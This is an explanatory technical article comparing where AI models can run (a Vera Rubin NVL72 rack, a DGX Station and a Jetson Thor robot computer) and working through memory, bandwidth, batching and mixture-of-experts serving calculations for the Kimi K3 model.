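# Where Advanced AI Can Run: Data Centres, Portable Servers and Robots

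## Three places a model can run and what separates them

An AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, whether it answers questions in a chat window or moves a robot's arm. Any computer with enough memory and speed can load that list and run the model. The computer may be one of thousands in a data centre, a box that two people can carry into an office, or a circuit board inside a robot. Each place offers different amounts of memory, computing power, electricity and cooling, which determine how large a model can run there, how fast it runs and how long it can run without being plugged in. The place also affects who can observe the model, alter it or switch it off.

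### Weights, tokens, chips and watts

Engineers call the numbers in a model's file weights, or parameters. Developers set them by training, in which computers process an enormous collection of text, images or recorded movements and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the model's predictions. Inference means using the finished model to get outputs. Ordinary inference doesn't change the weights, so a copy of the file works as well as the original. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without the developer's help. Developers of open-weight models publish the file for anyone to download.

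A model takes in and produces tokens, which are small units such as a word, part of a word, a patch of an image or a piece of a movement. Most language models produce one token at a time. For each token, the chip must fetch weights from memory and do billions of multiplications and additions with them, so its speed depends on both arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Arithmetic speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOPS). A teraFLOPS (TFLOPS) is a trillion operations per second and a petaFLOPS (PFLOPS) is a thousand trillion. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can read from its memory, and it often limits how fast a model generates text.

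Most of this arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are chips built for it, while a general-purpose processor (CPU) handles the rest. The most common accelerator is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first developed for video games. The American chip company NVIDIA designs the GPUs in all three example machines below.

Accelerators use two main kinds of memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of chips stacked beside the accelerator and joined to it by thousands of parallel connections. It is fast but expensive. LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, has far fewer connections and is much slower, but it costs less per gigabyte. The DGX Station, a deskside computer, contains both. NVIDIA lists 252 GB of HBM at 7.1 terabytes per second (TB/s) and 496 GB of LPDDR at 396 gigabytes per second (GB/s). At those rates, reading all the HBM once takes 36 milliseconds and reading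 all the LPDDR once takes 1.25 seconds. NVIDIA advertises the total as 748 GB of "coherent memory", which is accurate for capacity, but two-thirds of it is about eighteen times slower than the rest.

Electricity also needs two measures. Watts measure power, the rate at which a machine uses energy. Watt-hours measure the amount of energy used, so a machine that draws 100 W for an hour uses 100 watt-hours. Power determines what wiring and cooling a machine needs, since practically all the power that enters a chip leaves as heat. Stored energy determines how long a battery can run a machine. A humanoid robot's battery holds about 2 kilowatt-hours, according to *Where Does a Robot Think* (Chiam, Fong and Shan, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. If nothing else drew on it, that battery could run a 130 W robot computer for about 15 hours, a 1,600 W DGX Station for 75 minutes,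 or a 227 kW data-centre rack for 32 seconds.

### The three deployment forms

A deployment form is the kind of place where a model runs. The largest is the data centre, a site that supplies many machines with electricity, cooling and network connections. The machines stand in tall steel cabinets called racks. Supermicro (2026), a server manufacturer, sells plans for a standard unit of 1,152 GPUs, with sixteen racks for the GPUs and another twelve for networking and storage. The unit also needs cooling towers, equipment to circulate the coolant, transformers and backup batteries. Its total power budget is 5 megawatts, and customers can combine units to reach up to a gigawatt.

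A portable machine has its own cooling and storage and takes its electricity from a socket, a generator or a battery, so people can unplug it, move it and start it again somewhere else without preparing a building for it. Portable machines range from phones to servers in shipping containers. A DGX Station falls somewhere in the middle, though Supermicro's version weighs 40 kg, which makes it awkward to carry.

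A robot's onboard computer shares a body, and usually a battery, with motors, cameras and joints, and it has to produce each movement before the world has changed too much for the movement to make sense. Chiam and colleagues describe a split in the industry between running the model onboard, meaning on the robot itself, and offloading it to a computer elsewhere. Figure runs its Helix model onboard, while Physical Intelligence offloads its π0.7 model to an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU. A robot controlled by a model in a data centre is, for most purposes in this subject, a data-centre deployment, because the computing happens there.

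Most leading robot models have roughly 5 to 14 billion parameters, by the same analysis, while leading language models have trillions. Chiam and colleagues attribute this gap largely to whether companies start with the model or the hardware. A language-model company trains the best model it can and then works out how to serve it, whereas a robot maker starts with a computer that is cheap and fast enough to go into every robot and builds a model to fit. They also note that robot training data are scarce, so hardware is probably not the whole explanation.

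Much writing on the subject uses "edge" loosely, for everything outside the large data centres. In Communications of the ACM's *Bringing AI to the Edge*, the Berkeley researcher Shishir Patil applies it to telecommunications sites in major cities, smart home devices and smartwatches. The textbook *ML Systems* uses "edge" only for local servers in places such as factories, shops and hospitals, which draw hundreds of watts, and puts phones (3 to 5 W) and microcontrollers (thousandths of a watt) in separate classes. Here, "edge" means any computer outside a data centre, including portable machines and robots, which are named separately where the difference between them matters. Microcontrollers are excluded because they have only kilobytes of memory and an advanced model needs gigabytes.

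### Three reference machines

One machine stands for each form. The Vera Rubin NVL72 is a data-centre rack in which NVIDIA connects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs closely enough for them to work on one model together. The DGX Station is the portable machine. Jetson Thor is a computer for robots, which NVIDIA sells both as a bare module, the T5000, and as a developer kit with ports and a fan. (A cheaper module, the T4000, has half the memory.)

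| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | DGX Station | Jetson Thor (T5000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment form | Data centre | Portable machine | Robot |
| Processors | 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs | 1 GPU, 1 CPU | 1 GPU, 1 CPU |
| HBM | 20.7 TB at 1,400 TB/s | 252 GB at 7.1 TB/s | None |
| LPDDR | Up to 54 TB | 496 GB at 396 GB/s | 128 GB at 273 GB/s |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic, dense | 2,520 PFLOPS | 15 PFLOPS | 1.035 PFLOPS |
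| Peak 4-bit arithmetic, sparse | 3,600 PFLOPS | 20 PFLOPS | 2.07 PFLOPS |
| Power | About 227 kW | 1,600 W | 40 to 130 W |
| Weight or size | About 1.8 tonnes | 40 kg | 100 × 87 mm module |
| Cooling | Liquid from the building, entering at 45 °C | Closed liquid loop and fans | Metal plate with heat pipe |
| Price | About $5 million for the previous model | $125,990 | $4,999 module, $5,499 kit |

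The rack's power figure comes from Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, which sizes liquid cooling for 227 kW per rack. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists a maximum of 240 kW. Both are best read as ceilings, because NVIDIA expects a 100 MW site to hold about 40,000 of these GPUs, or some 556 racks, which leaves only 180 kW per rack, including its share of the power used by the rest of the site. Published bandwidth figures also vary a little. Supermicro still advertises 1.6 petabytes per second (1,600 TB/s) for the rack, but NVIDIA now lists 19.2 TB/s per GPU, or just under 1,400 TB/s for all 72.

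TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Vera Rubin Promises 10x Efficiency as AI Power Demands Surge* puts the rack's weight at close to two tons. ServerNews' *Фото дня* (2026), a report on a delivery to Microsoft, gives about 1.8 tonnes and adds that the rack is fragile enough to need special transport and a building prepared for the load. NVIDIA publishes no price and refers buyers to its sales staff. The figure of about $5 million is for the preceding generation and comes from purchase orders cited in *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?*, a page by the venture capital firm Wing, so it indicates only the order of magnitude.

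Several manufacturers build versions of the DGX Station to one specification, as ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA DGX Station Systems Available At Last* explains. The table gives the weight of Supermicro's version, from its *GPU SuperServer ARS-511GD-NB-LCC-01-G2* (2026), and a retailer's price, from Newegg's *Supermicro GPU ARS-511GD-NB-LCC, Super AI Station*. The Jetson Thor kit cost $3,499 at launch and now costs $5,499. Notebookcheck found that the module had gone from $2,999 to $4,999 for buyers of a thousand or more. A DGX Station still costs about 23 times as much as a Thor kit, but its HBM has 26 times the bandwidth of Thor's memory, so the two cost roughly the same per unit of bandwidth.

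All three machines have to get rid of heat, but they depend on their surroundings to different degrees. The rack's trays contain no fans, and the building must supply coolant. NVIDIA designed the system to accept liquid at 45 °C, which is warm enough for outdoor air to cool without refrigeration. The DGX Station keeps its liquid in a closed loop inside the case and needs a room between 15 and 32 °C. In North America it also needs a 20-amp NEMA 5-20 outlet, according to Supermicro, rather than the more common 15-amp household socket. The NVIDIA datasheet for the Thor module lists a heat-transfer plate with a heat pipe, and the robot builder has to provide a way to carry heat away from that plate.

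### Sparse and dense figures

The table has two rows for arithmetic because manufacturers quote peak speed in two ways. Engineers can often set some of a model's weights to zero without much harm. If the zeros fall in a regular pattern, NVIDIA's chips can skip the multiplications that involve them. The "sparse" figure is the peak speed for a model with that pattern. The "dense" figure is the peak speed when the chip does every multiplication, so it is the safer one to use for a model that nobody has specially prepared.

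The ratio between sparse and dense figures varies by machine. Thor's sparse figure is exactly double its dense one, while the rack's is 1.43 times as high and the DGX Station's 1.33 times. Comparing one machine's sparse figure with another's dense figure can reverse the result. Thor's sparse peak works out at 15.9 TFLOPS per watt and the rack's dense peak at 11.1, which would make the robot computer more efficient. Thor's dense peak is 8.0, so the rack is more efficient when dense figures are used for both.

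The rack's dense peak is 2,520 PFLOPS with 4-bit numbers but only 288 PFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, so comparisons must also use the same number format. All of these figures are peaks, which real workloads seldom reach.

### Size and efficiency

Dividing each machine's capacity by its maximum power gives a rough measure of efficiency.

| Per watt | Vera Rubin NVL72 | DGX Station | Jetson Thor |
|---|---|---|---|
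| All memory | 0.33 GB | 0.47 GB | 0.98 GB |
| Fastest memory only | 0.09 GB | 0.16 GB | 0.98 GB |
| Bandwidth of fastest memory | 6.2 GB/s | 4.4 GB/s | 2.1 GB/s |
| Dense 4-bit arithmetic | 11.1 TFLOPS | 9.4 TFLOPS | 8.0 TFLOPS |

The rack has about 5,100 times Thor's bandwidth and 2,400 times its arithmetic speed, but it draws about 1,750 times the power. Per watt, the rack has only three times the bandwidth and 1.4 times the arithmetic speed. Thor has more memory capacity per watt, three times as much if all the rack's memory is counted and eleven times as much if only its HBM is, because LPDDR provides a lot of capacity for little power.

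These ratios are approximate because the power figures cover different equipment. Thor's 130 W is for the module alone, the DGX Station's 1,600 W is for the whole computer, and the rack's 227 kW excludes the rest of the data centre. Dividing the 5 MW for Supermicro's unit among its sixteen GPU racks gives 312 kW each, which lowers the rack's bandwidth per watt to 4.5 GB/s. NVIDIA's lower-power plan of 180 kW per rack raises it to 7.8 GB/s. With either figure, efficiency differs by less than a factor of ten across systems whose sizes differ by a factor of thousands.

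The similarity is less surprising because Thor and the DGX Station both use NVIDIA's Blackwell design, and Chiam and colleagues point out that Thor is made with the same TSMC process as the Blackwell chips in data centres. *ML Systems* argues that engineering principles from one end of the hardware range barely apply at the other, which is reasonable for a range from megawatts to milliwatts. But a rack and a robot computer use the same kinds of chip for the same kind of work, and the difference is that the robot has far less power to run them.

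Small machines are not interchangeable with a large one, even when they are equally efficient. About 1,750 Thor modules would draw as much power as one rack and hold 223 TB of memory in total, three times as much as the rack. But running one large model across them would be harder than on the rack, because their connections are much slower. Each GPU in the rack exchanges data with the others at 3 TB/s, whereas the fast network port on a Thor kit carries 12.5 GB/s in each direction.

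## How memory decides which models fit a machine and how fast they run

Two short formulas show whether a model fits in a machine's memory and how fast the machine can run it for a single user. The main example is Kimi K3, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Moonshot published the weights, so anyone can check the model's dimensions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the dimensions of their leading models secret.

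### How much memory a model needs

A model needs memory for its weights and for the KV cache, the working memory that it keeps for each conversation:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8 + KV cache

A model with 5 billion parameters takes 10 GB at 16 bits per weight, a common precision in training. Storing each weight with fewer bits, called quantization, reduces that to 5 GB at 8 bits and 2.5 GB at 4 bits, usually with some loss of accuracy.

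Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. At 4 bits each, they would take 1.4 TB, but the download is about 1.56 TB. Part of the difference comes from the storage format, which adds an 8-bit scaling factor to every group of 32 weights, raising their average to 4.25 bits. The configuration details in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* show that Moonshot also left some parts of the model uncompressed, including the attention layers. If those parts use 16 bits per weight, the published dimensions imply about 2.72 trillion weights at 4.25 bits and 55 billion at 16 bits, for a total of 1.56 TB.

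The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack has 20.7 TB of HBM, and K3's weights fill less than 8% of it. Six of the rack's 72 GPUs, with 288 GB each, could hold them. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), nevertheless recommends 64 or more accelerators because large groups of closely connected chips serve the model more efficiently.

The DGX Station has 748 GB of memory, including its slow LPDDR, which is less than half of what K3 needs. K3 would fit only if its weights were compressed to about 2.1 bits each, leaving no memory for a conversation. To fit in Jetson Thor's 128 GB, they would have to average about a third of a bit each.

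### Total and active parameters

K3 uses only a small part of its weights for each token, a design known as a mixture of experts. Of its 93 layers, 92 each contain 896 small networks called experts, and a router picks 16 of them for each token. Two more experts in each layer process every token. The model card gives 104 billion active parameters, which are the weights used to process a single token. Figures of about 50 billion also circulate. The 16 experts chosen in each layer contain about 49 billion weights in total, so the lower figure probably leaves out the attention layers and other parts that every token uses.

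The next token may need a different 16 experts in every layer, so the machine has to keep all 896 available. A mixture of experts therefore reduces arithmetic and memory reads but requires more memory capacity. *Entries for July 14, 2026* (2026), a set of personal notes on the economics of inference, cites earlier research in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters did as well as an ordinary model with 1.3 billion parameters. Having 64 times as many weights was thus roughly as effective as making the model four times as large. That research used an older technique, and newer designs may benefit more from their extra weights.

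Software can also leave some of the experts on a solid-state drive and fetch them when the router picks them. With K3, a DGX Station would have to leave more than half of the experts there. The experts chosen for each token take up 26 GB, so about 15 GB would have to come from the drive. At 10 GB/s, a good speed for a drive, that takes 1.5 seconds per token. The model would run, but a page of text would take more than ten minutes.

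### Why reading is limited by arithmetic and writing by memory

For every active weight, the chip does one multiplication and one addition per token, so K3 needs about 208 billion operations per token, whether it is reading the token or producing it. But how often the chip has to fetch the weights differs greatly between reading and producing tokens.

Inference begins with prefill, in which the model processes its input. All the input already exists, so the chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens before fetching the next one. The next stage is decode, in which the model produces its output one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip can't process them together. For each token, it fetches all the active weights and uses each one for two operations. It then has to fetch them again for the next token, because the small memory on the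 chip can't hold them all.

K3's active weights take up roughly 135 GB, of which the chosen experts account for only 26 GB. The total would be 52 GB if all the active weights used 4 bits, but some parts are uncompressed. The table compares the two phases on a Vera Rubin NVL72, assuming that all 72 GPUs share the work perfectly and reach their peak speeds for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Kimi K3 on one rack | Decode, 1 token | Prefill, 100,000 tokens |
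|---|---|---|
| Operations | 208 billion | 20.8 quadrillion |
| Weights read | 135 GB | 1.56 TB |
| Operations per byte | 1.5 | 13,300 |
| Time for the arithmetic | 0.7 microseconds | 72 milliseconds |
| Time to read the weights | 96 microseconds | 1.1 milliseconds |

A chip can fetch and calculate at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long the job takes. In decode, the arithmetic units would spend more than 99% of the time waiting for memory. In prefill, the memory would spend most of the time waiting for the arithmetic. (The table leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which makes a long prefill slower still.)

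Engineers call this comparison the roofline model. The attainable speed is either the chip's peak arithmetic speed or its memory bandwidth multiplied by the operations per byte, whichever is lower. A graph of speed against operations per byte looks like the outline of a roof, rising and then going flat at the peak. It goes flat where the operations per byte equal the peak arithmetic speed divided by the bandwidth. For the rack, that is 206 operations per byte with 16-bit arithmetic and 1,800 with 4-bit arithmetic. The 4-bit figure is about 2,100 for the DGX Station and 3,800 for Thor. Decoding for a single user with 4-bit weights does 4 operations per byte, so memory bandwidth keeps all three machines several hundred times slower than their 4-bit peak.

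The number of users and the length of the input can change which limit applies. An operator who serves many users at once can use each fetched weight for all of them, which increases the operations per byte in decode. In prefill, a short input may not provide enough work to keep the arithmetic units busy. An ordinary model with 4-bit weights passes the rack's 16-bit threshold with an input of about 50 tokens. In K3, each expert receives on average one token in 56, so the input must be roughly 3,000 tokens long before arithmetic becomes the limit for the experts.

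NVIDIA sells the same chip with two different memory configurations, so comparing them shows how much memory affects speed. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* describes the H200 as an H100 with more and faster memory but no extra computing power, and puts its output at up to 1.9 times the H100's on Llama 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters. The H200's memory bandwidth is only 1.43 times as high (4.8 TB/s against 3.35 TB/s, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*), so its larger capacity probably explains the rest of the gain. At 8 bits per weight, Llama 70B leaves 10 GB free on an H100 and 71 GB on an H200, which lets the H200 hold many more conversations at once.

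### The speed limit for a single user

Since memory is the limit in decode, the highest possible speed for one user is:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ (bytes of active weights + bytes of KV cache read per token)

For a mixture of experts, decode loads only the active weights for each token. Srivastava, Modi and colleagues, writing for the cloud company DigitalOcean, describe it as loading all of a model's weights, which is right for an ordinary model. At 52 GB per token, the rack's 1,400 TB/s would allow about 27,000 tokens per second, but at the more realistic 135 GB, the limit is about 10,400.

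Real speeds are far lower. Morph's *InferenceX, explained* reports a run of SemiAnalysis's InferenceX benchmark in which K3 took 1.69 seconds to produce its first token on NVIDIA's B300 GPUs, then generated 220 tokens per second for a single user. A server with eight B300s has about 64 TB/s of memory bandwidth, which would limit it to about 470 tokens per second. If the run used one such server, it reached a little under half of that limit.

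The main reason is that a model's layers have to run in order. At 10,400 tokens per second, each of K3's 93 layers would have about one microsecond to fetch its weights, do its calculations and pass on the result. However high the bandwidth is, it takes time to start a calculation, wait for the first bytes from memory and exchange results between chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, bandwidth rises two to three times with each generation of GPUs, but the delay before data arrives has not improved. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) therefore adds delays and network bandwidth to the two limits in the roofline model.

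One user also can't use a whole rack's memory. If each expert sits on a single GPU, the 16 experts chosen in a layer are on at most 16 of the 72 GPUs, and the other GPUs have no chosen experts to read.

Better software can recover some of the lost speed. TileRT, which compiles all the steps of decode into one continuous job, ran the 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5 at up to 500 tokens per second for one user on a single server of B200 GPUs. Operators can also exceed the formula's limit by using a small model to guess several tokens ahead. The large model checks the guesses together, so one pass through its weights can yield more than one token. K3 has no built-in component for guessing, but an operator can add a separate one.

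### A robot model on a Thor

A robot model with 5 billion parameters takes 10 GB at 16 bits per weight, or 8% of a Jetson Thor's memory. Thor's memory bandwidth is 273 GB/s, so it can read all the weights at most 27 times per second. At 4 bits, the model takes 2.5 GB and the limit rises to 109 times per second.

Thor could hold a much larger model, but the model would run too slowly for most robots. One that filled all 128 GB and used every weight each time could run only about twice per second. A model that filled the DGX Station's HBM in the same way could run 28 times per second, and one that filled the rack's HBM could run 68 times. Bandwidth is therefore a tighter limit than capacity on Thor, which helps to explain why most leading robot models are so small. K3 exceeds both limits. Its active weights alone are larger than Thor's memory, and reading them at Thor's bandwidth would take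 half a second per token.

A mixture-of-experts model can suit a machine with plenty of slow memory. A model with 100 billion parameters, 5 billion of them active for each token, would take up 50 GB at 4 bits per parameter but would read no more data per token than the 5-billion-parameter model.

Robots also do a lot of prefill, because every set of camera images is new input. If the images and instructions come to 1,000 tokens, a 5-billion-parameter model needs 10 trillion operations to process them. That takes about 10 milliseconds at Thor's dense 4-bit peak, and fetching the 4-bit weights takes about 9 milliseconds. A robot builder therefore has to consider both compute and memory bandwidth, whereas bandwidth matters most for a single user chatting with a language model.

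### Long conversations and many agents

When a language model produces a token, its attention layers compare that token with all the earlier ones. To do this, they need two sets of numbers for each earlier token, called keys and values. Calculating these again for every new token would be very wasteful, so the software stores them in the KV cache ("KV" stands for "key-value"). The cache grows with every token that the model reads or produces:

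cache in bytes = tokens × layers that keep a cache × numbers per layer × bytes per number

For K3, that is 24 layers with 576 numbers of 2 bytes each, or about 28 KB per token. A conversation of a million tokens, the longest that K3 accepts, therefore needs 29 GB.

This is small for a model of K3's size, because of two choices Moonshot made in its design. First, only 24 of the 93 layers keep information on every token. The other 69 keep a record of fixed size, however long the conversation gets, as *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) explains. Second, in the 24 layers, K3 compresses the keys and values from 24,576 numbers per token to 576. With neither measure, a million-token conversation would need 4.8 TB, three times as much as the weights.

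A long conversation also slows the model down, because the chips reread the conversation's cache for each new token. With a full 29 GB cache, the chips running K3 read 164 GB per token instead of 135 GB, which lowers the maximum speed by about 18%. The slowdown is much larger for a model with a less compact cache.

Users can share one copy of the weights, but each conversation needs its own cache. AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, need more cache. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a benchmark based on coding agents, in which every step carries the accumulated history and an agent can start further conversations for parts of its task. Suppose an agent running on K3 starts ten further conversations, and all eleven reach 200,000 tokens. Together they need about 61 GB of cache. Six GPUs from the rack, just enough to hold K3, would have room left for two such groups,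 and the whole rack for about 300.

Once its memory is full, a server has to discard some caches and repeat the prefill when those conversations resume. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports a test of this by WEKA and Nebius. They ran the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one server with eight B300 GPUs, using 512 simultaneous sessions taken from more than 5,000 real coding sessions. When the server could keep caches only in HBM, 60% of its prefill work repeated work it had already done. With shared solid-state storage added for the caches, it produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour, and the share of successful requests that got a first token within five seconds rose from 44% to 97%. WEKA sells storage systems, so it has an interest in this result, but Moonshot's prices also suggest that repeated prefill is expensive. Moonshot charges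 $3.00 per million input tokens for K3 when it has to process them and $0.30 when they are already in a cache.

### The Inference Performance Index

Buyers and governments often compare AI chips by arithmetic speed alone. This made more sense for training, which keeps the arithmetic units much busier than decode does. For inference, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes the Inference Performance Index, which the research group Epoch AI published on November 9, 2026. The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. It estimates how much work a chip can do on a fixed set of tasks relative to NVIDIA's GB300.

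The results can differ greatly from a comparison of arithmetic speeds. On the agent workloads in Epoch's model, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, the leading chip of 2023, according to Nexithon Technologies. Its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. The index gives a GPU in a 72-GPU GB300 rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon, because the rack closely connects more GPUs.

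The factor of 25 is much larger than the improvement in any single specification. Part of the explanation is probably that the weights take up a fixed amount of memory, and only the remainder can hold the caches for conversations. Three servers with eight H100s each have 1.92 TB of memory in total, and loading K3 leaves about 15 GB free per GPU. On a Vera Rubin NVL72, it leaves 266 GB free per GPU. Each GPU in the rack therefore has nearly 18 times as much room for caches as an H100, with only 3.6 times as much memory.

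The index is an estimate from a model of how chips work, and its figures apply to the workloads Epoch chose. For a single user with short conversations, the GB300's lead over the H100 would be much smaller, because spare memory for caches would hardly matter.

The choice of measure also affects estimates of how much AI the world can run. Epoch combined the index with data on chip sales and estimated that inference capacity grew 4.6 times in one year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times (Li, 2026, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Counting only operations per second would have missed much of the increase in the number of agents that the world's chips can serve.

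Arithmetic speed can be just as misleading for small machines. The DGX Station has about 14 times Thor's dense 4-bit arithmetic speed but 26 times its memory bandwidth. For one person generating text with a model that fits in the DGX Station's HBM, its advantage over Thor is therefore almost twice what you would expect from arithmetic speed alone.

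## Why training and cheap service need many connected chips

When a language model writes for one person, its chips spend more than 99% of the time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. An operator can use that idle time to serve other people, which makes each token far cheaper on a busy shared machine than on a private one. The saving grows with the number of users and, for models like Kimi K3, with the number of connected chips. Training needs even more chips because it takes more arithmetic than a small machine could do in a human lifetime.

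### How batching divides the cost of reading weights

One user's tokens don't depend on another's, so a server can compute the next token for 100 users together, fetching each weight once and applying it to all 100. Engineers call this batching, and the batch size is the number of sequences (conversations or documents in progress) that the server processes together.

A 2023 blog post, *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, gives the example of a model with 1.6 trillion 8-bit weights running on 20 H100s. The chips reach about 0.2% of their peak arithmetic speed when serving one user, and might reach 20% when serving 100. The post estimates that a provider needs about 1,000 simultaneous users to make good use of the chips. If each customer uses the model for ten minutes a day, that requires at least 144,000 customers.

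Larger batches stop helping once the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, the two times are:

reading time = weights × bytes per weight ÷ memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2 × weights × batch size ÷ arithmetic speed

Setting them equal gives the break-even batch size:

break-even batch size = bytes per weight × arithmetic speed ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth)

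For one Rubin GPU, NVIDIA lists 17.5 petaFLOPS of dense 8-bit arithmetic and 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth. A 4-bit weight takes half a byte, so the break-even batch size is about 230. (The 8-bit speed applies to models such as K3, which stores most of its weights in 4 bits but multiplies them by 8-bit numbers.)

Until a batch reaches 230 sequences, adding another user barely increases the time per token, because the chip has to read the weights anyway. Beyond that point, each extra user slows down all the others and the cost per token stops falling. Erdil, who derives the same formula, concludes that a provider with enough demand should run each copy of the model at the break-even batch size and send additional users to another copy.

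The number of weights cancels out, so the break-even size depends on the chip and the number format, not on the model's size. If the arithmetic also uses 4-bit numbers, the break-even size is about 460 for a Rubin GPU, 530 for the DGX Station and 950 for Jetson Thor. The smaller machines therefore need more simultaneous users to keep their arithmetic units busy, but they usually have fewer, and a robot normally has only one.

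### Why a mixture of experts needs even more users

K3's router sends each token to 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, or one in 56. A batch of 230 sequences therefore gives each expert only about four tokens. To give each expert 230 tokens, the server needs a batch 56 times as large, or about 12,800 sequences.

Small batches also save less weight reading than they would with an ordinary model, because different users' tokens mostly go to different experts. The table shows how much weight data the chips read for each token K3 produces, assuming tokens go to experts independently and evenly.

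| Sequences in the batch | Experts read per layer | Weights read per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 135 GB |
| 8 | 120 | 38 GB |
| 64 | 613 | 17 GB |
| 512 | 896 | 3 GB |
| 12,800 | 896 | 0.12 GB |

Serving 64 users reduces the reading per token by a factor of eight with K3, compared with a factor of 64 with an ordinary model.

Batching doesn't reduce how much KV cache the chips must read for each token, because each conversation has its own cache. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded for its benchmark, the median turn began with 142,000 input tokens, which take up about 3.9 GB of cache in K3. A Vera Rubin NVL72 has room for about 4,900 such conversations, well short of K3's break-even batch size of 12,800. With 4,900 conversations in a batch, the chips would read 0.3 GB of weights and 3.9 GB of cache per new token. So an operator can reach the break-even size only with fairly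 short conversations, and for long ones memory remains the limit however many users there are.

### Why Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators

The break-even calculation helps explain why Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators for K3, even though six of the rack's GPUs could hold it.

Suppose an operator has 64 GPUs and 200 conversations for each. If the operator splits them into eight groups of eight GPUs, each with its own copy of K3, each group has 1,600 conversations and each expert receives 29 tokens at a time. If all 64 GPUs work as one group, the single copy of each expert receives tokens from all 12,800 conversations, or 229 at a time, which is almost exactly the break-even size. Keeping one copy of the weights instead of eight also frees about 11 TB of memory for caches.

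Each accelerator in a larger group has fewer experts to read. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), dividing K3's experts among 8, 16 or 32 accelerators gives each one 112, 56 or 28 experts per layer, respectively. With 64 accelerators, each has 14.

The disadvantage is the traffic between GPUs. Most of a token's 16 experts are on other GPUs, so in each of 92 layers the token's data has to travel to them and the results have to come back before the next layer can start. K3 sends 3,584 numbers to each expert and gets as many back. Over all 92 layers, that is about 21 MB per token if each number takes 2 bytes.

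SemiAnalysis derives a formula for how long this traffic takes compared with the experts' arithmetic. For a large group of GPUs, it is approximately:

communication time ÷ arithmetic time = (bytes sent and returned per number × arithmetic speed) ÷ (6 × expert width × link speed)

The expert width, 3,072 in K3, is the number of values an expert calculates internally. The link speed is for one direction only. NVIDIA gives 3 TB/s for each Rubin GPU's connection to the rest of the rack, which probably means 1.5 TB/s each way. If each number takes 2 bytes in each direction, communication takes about 2.5 times as long as the arithmetic. The network between racks provides 0.225 TB/s each way per GPU, so communication over it takes about 17 times as long as the arithmetic.

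These ratios assume peak arithmetic speed, which chips don't reach in practice. Operators can also reduce the traffic by sending 8-bit numbers, and they can transfer data for one part of the batch while the GPUs calculate another. With these measures, the links inside a rack can roughly keep up with the chips, but the network between racks is still much too slow. A group of 64 GPUs fits inside one NVL72 rack, which holds 72.

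Moonshot seems to have designed K3 with this traffic in mind. SemiAnalysis points out that K3 uses 16 experts per token, up from eight in its predecessor, K2, but sends each expert half as many numbers, so the traffic per layer stays the same. Wider experts also help because they do more arithmetic on each number they receive.

K3 can also run on smaller groups of chips. NVIDIA publishes instructions for running it on 16 GB300, 32 H200 or 48 GB200 GPUs, and the cloud company Runpod ran it on one server with eight B300s. When SemiAnalysis tested K3 on a single B300 server, throughput rose until about eight coding sessions were running at once. After that, the server ran out of memory for caches, and the share of input it could take from a cache fell below 10%. With enough memory, that share could have been 95%.

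That server had room for 3.25 million tokens of cache. At 28 KB per token, that many tokens should take about 90 GB, but the server has more than 700 GB free after loading K3. Each of the eight GPUs probably kept its own copy of every cache, a common side effect of splitting a model's attention layers across chips.

### How much time chips spend communicating

How much the traffic slows a server depends on its links and on how the operator divides the model. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (Yuan, Xi and Liu, 2026), by researchers at the Chinese server maker Inspur, reports 768 simulations of 32 GPUs running K3 and three other mixture-of-experts models. The simulations covered every combination of the four models, six server layouts, four ways of dividing the model, two methods of combining partial results and four network settings. Each simulation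 processed an input of 4,096 tokens.

In the runs with network congestion control, communication accounted for between 89.9% and 95.8% of the average completion time, depending on the model. But the simulated servers had no rack-scale links. Each GPU's connection carried 64 GB/s in each direction, about 23 times less than in a Vera Rubin rack, while its 16-bit arithmetic was only four times slower than a Rubin GPU's. The simulation also made the GPUs wait during every transfer, which real serving software tries to avoid. The result is evidence that ordinary server connections are poorly suited to spreading a large model across GPUs, but it provides little information about how much time a rack loses to communication.

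The comparison of ways to divide the model is more widely useful. An operator can give each GPU whole experts, or split each layer's calculations across several GPUs, which must then combine their partial results. Yuan and colleagues found that splitting each layer 16 ways took 3.7 to 4.4 times as long as splitting it two ways and spreading the experts over 16 groups.

Even with very fast links, adding chips eventually slows the model down for a single user, because the extra delay from messages between chips outweighs the time saved in reading weights. Erdil derives the number of GPUs beyond which this happens. For Llama 70B with 16-bit weights on H100s and a delay of one microsecond per message, his formula gives about 26 GPUs, which would generate about 240 tokens per second.

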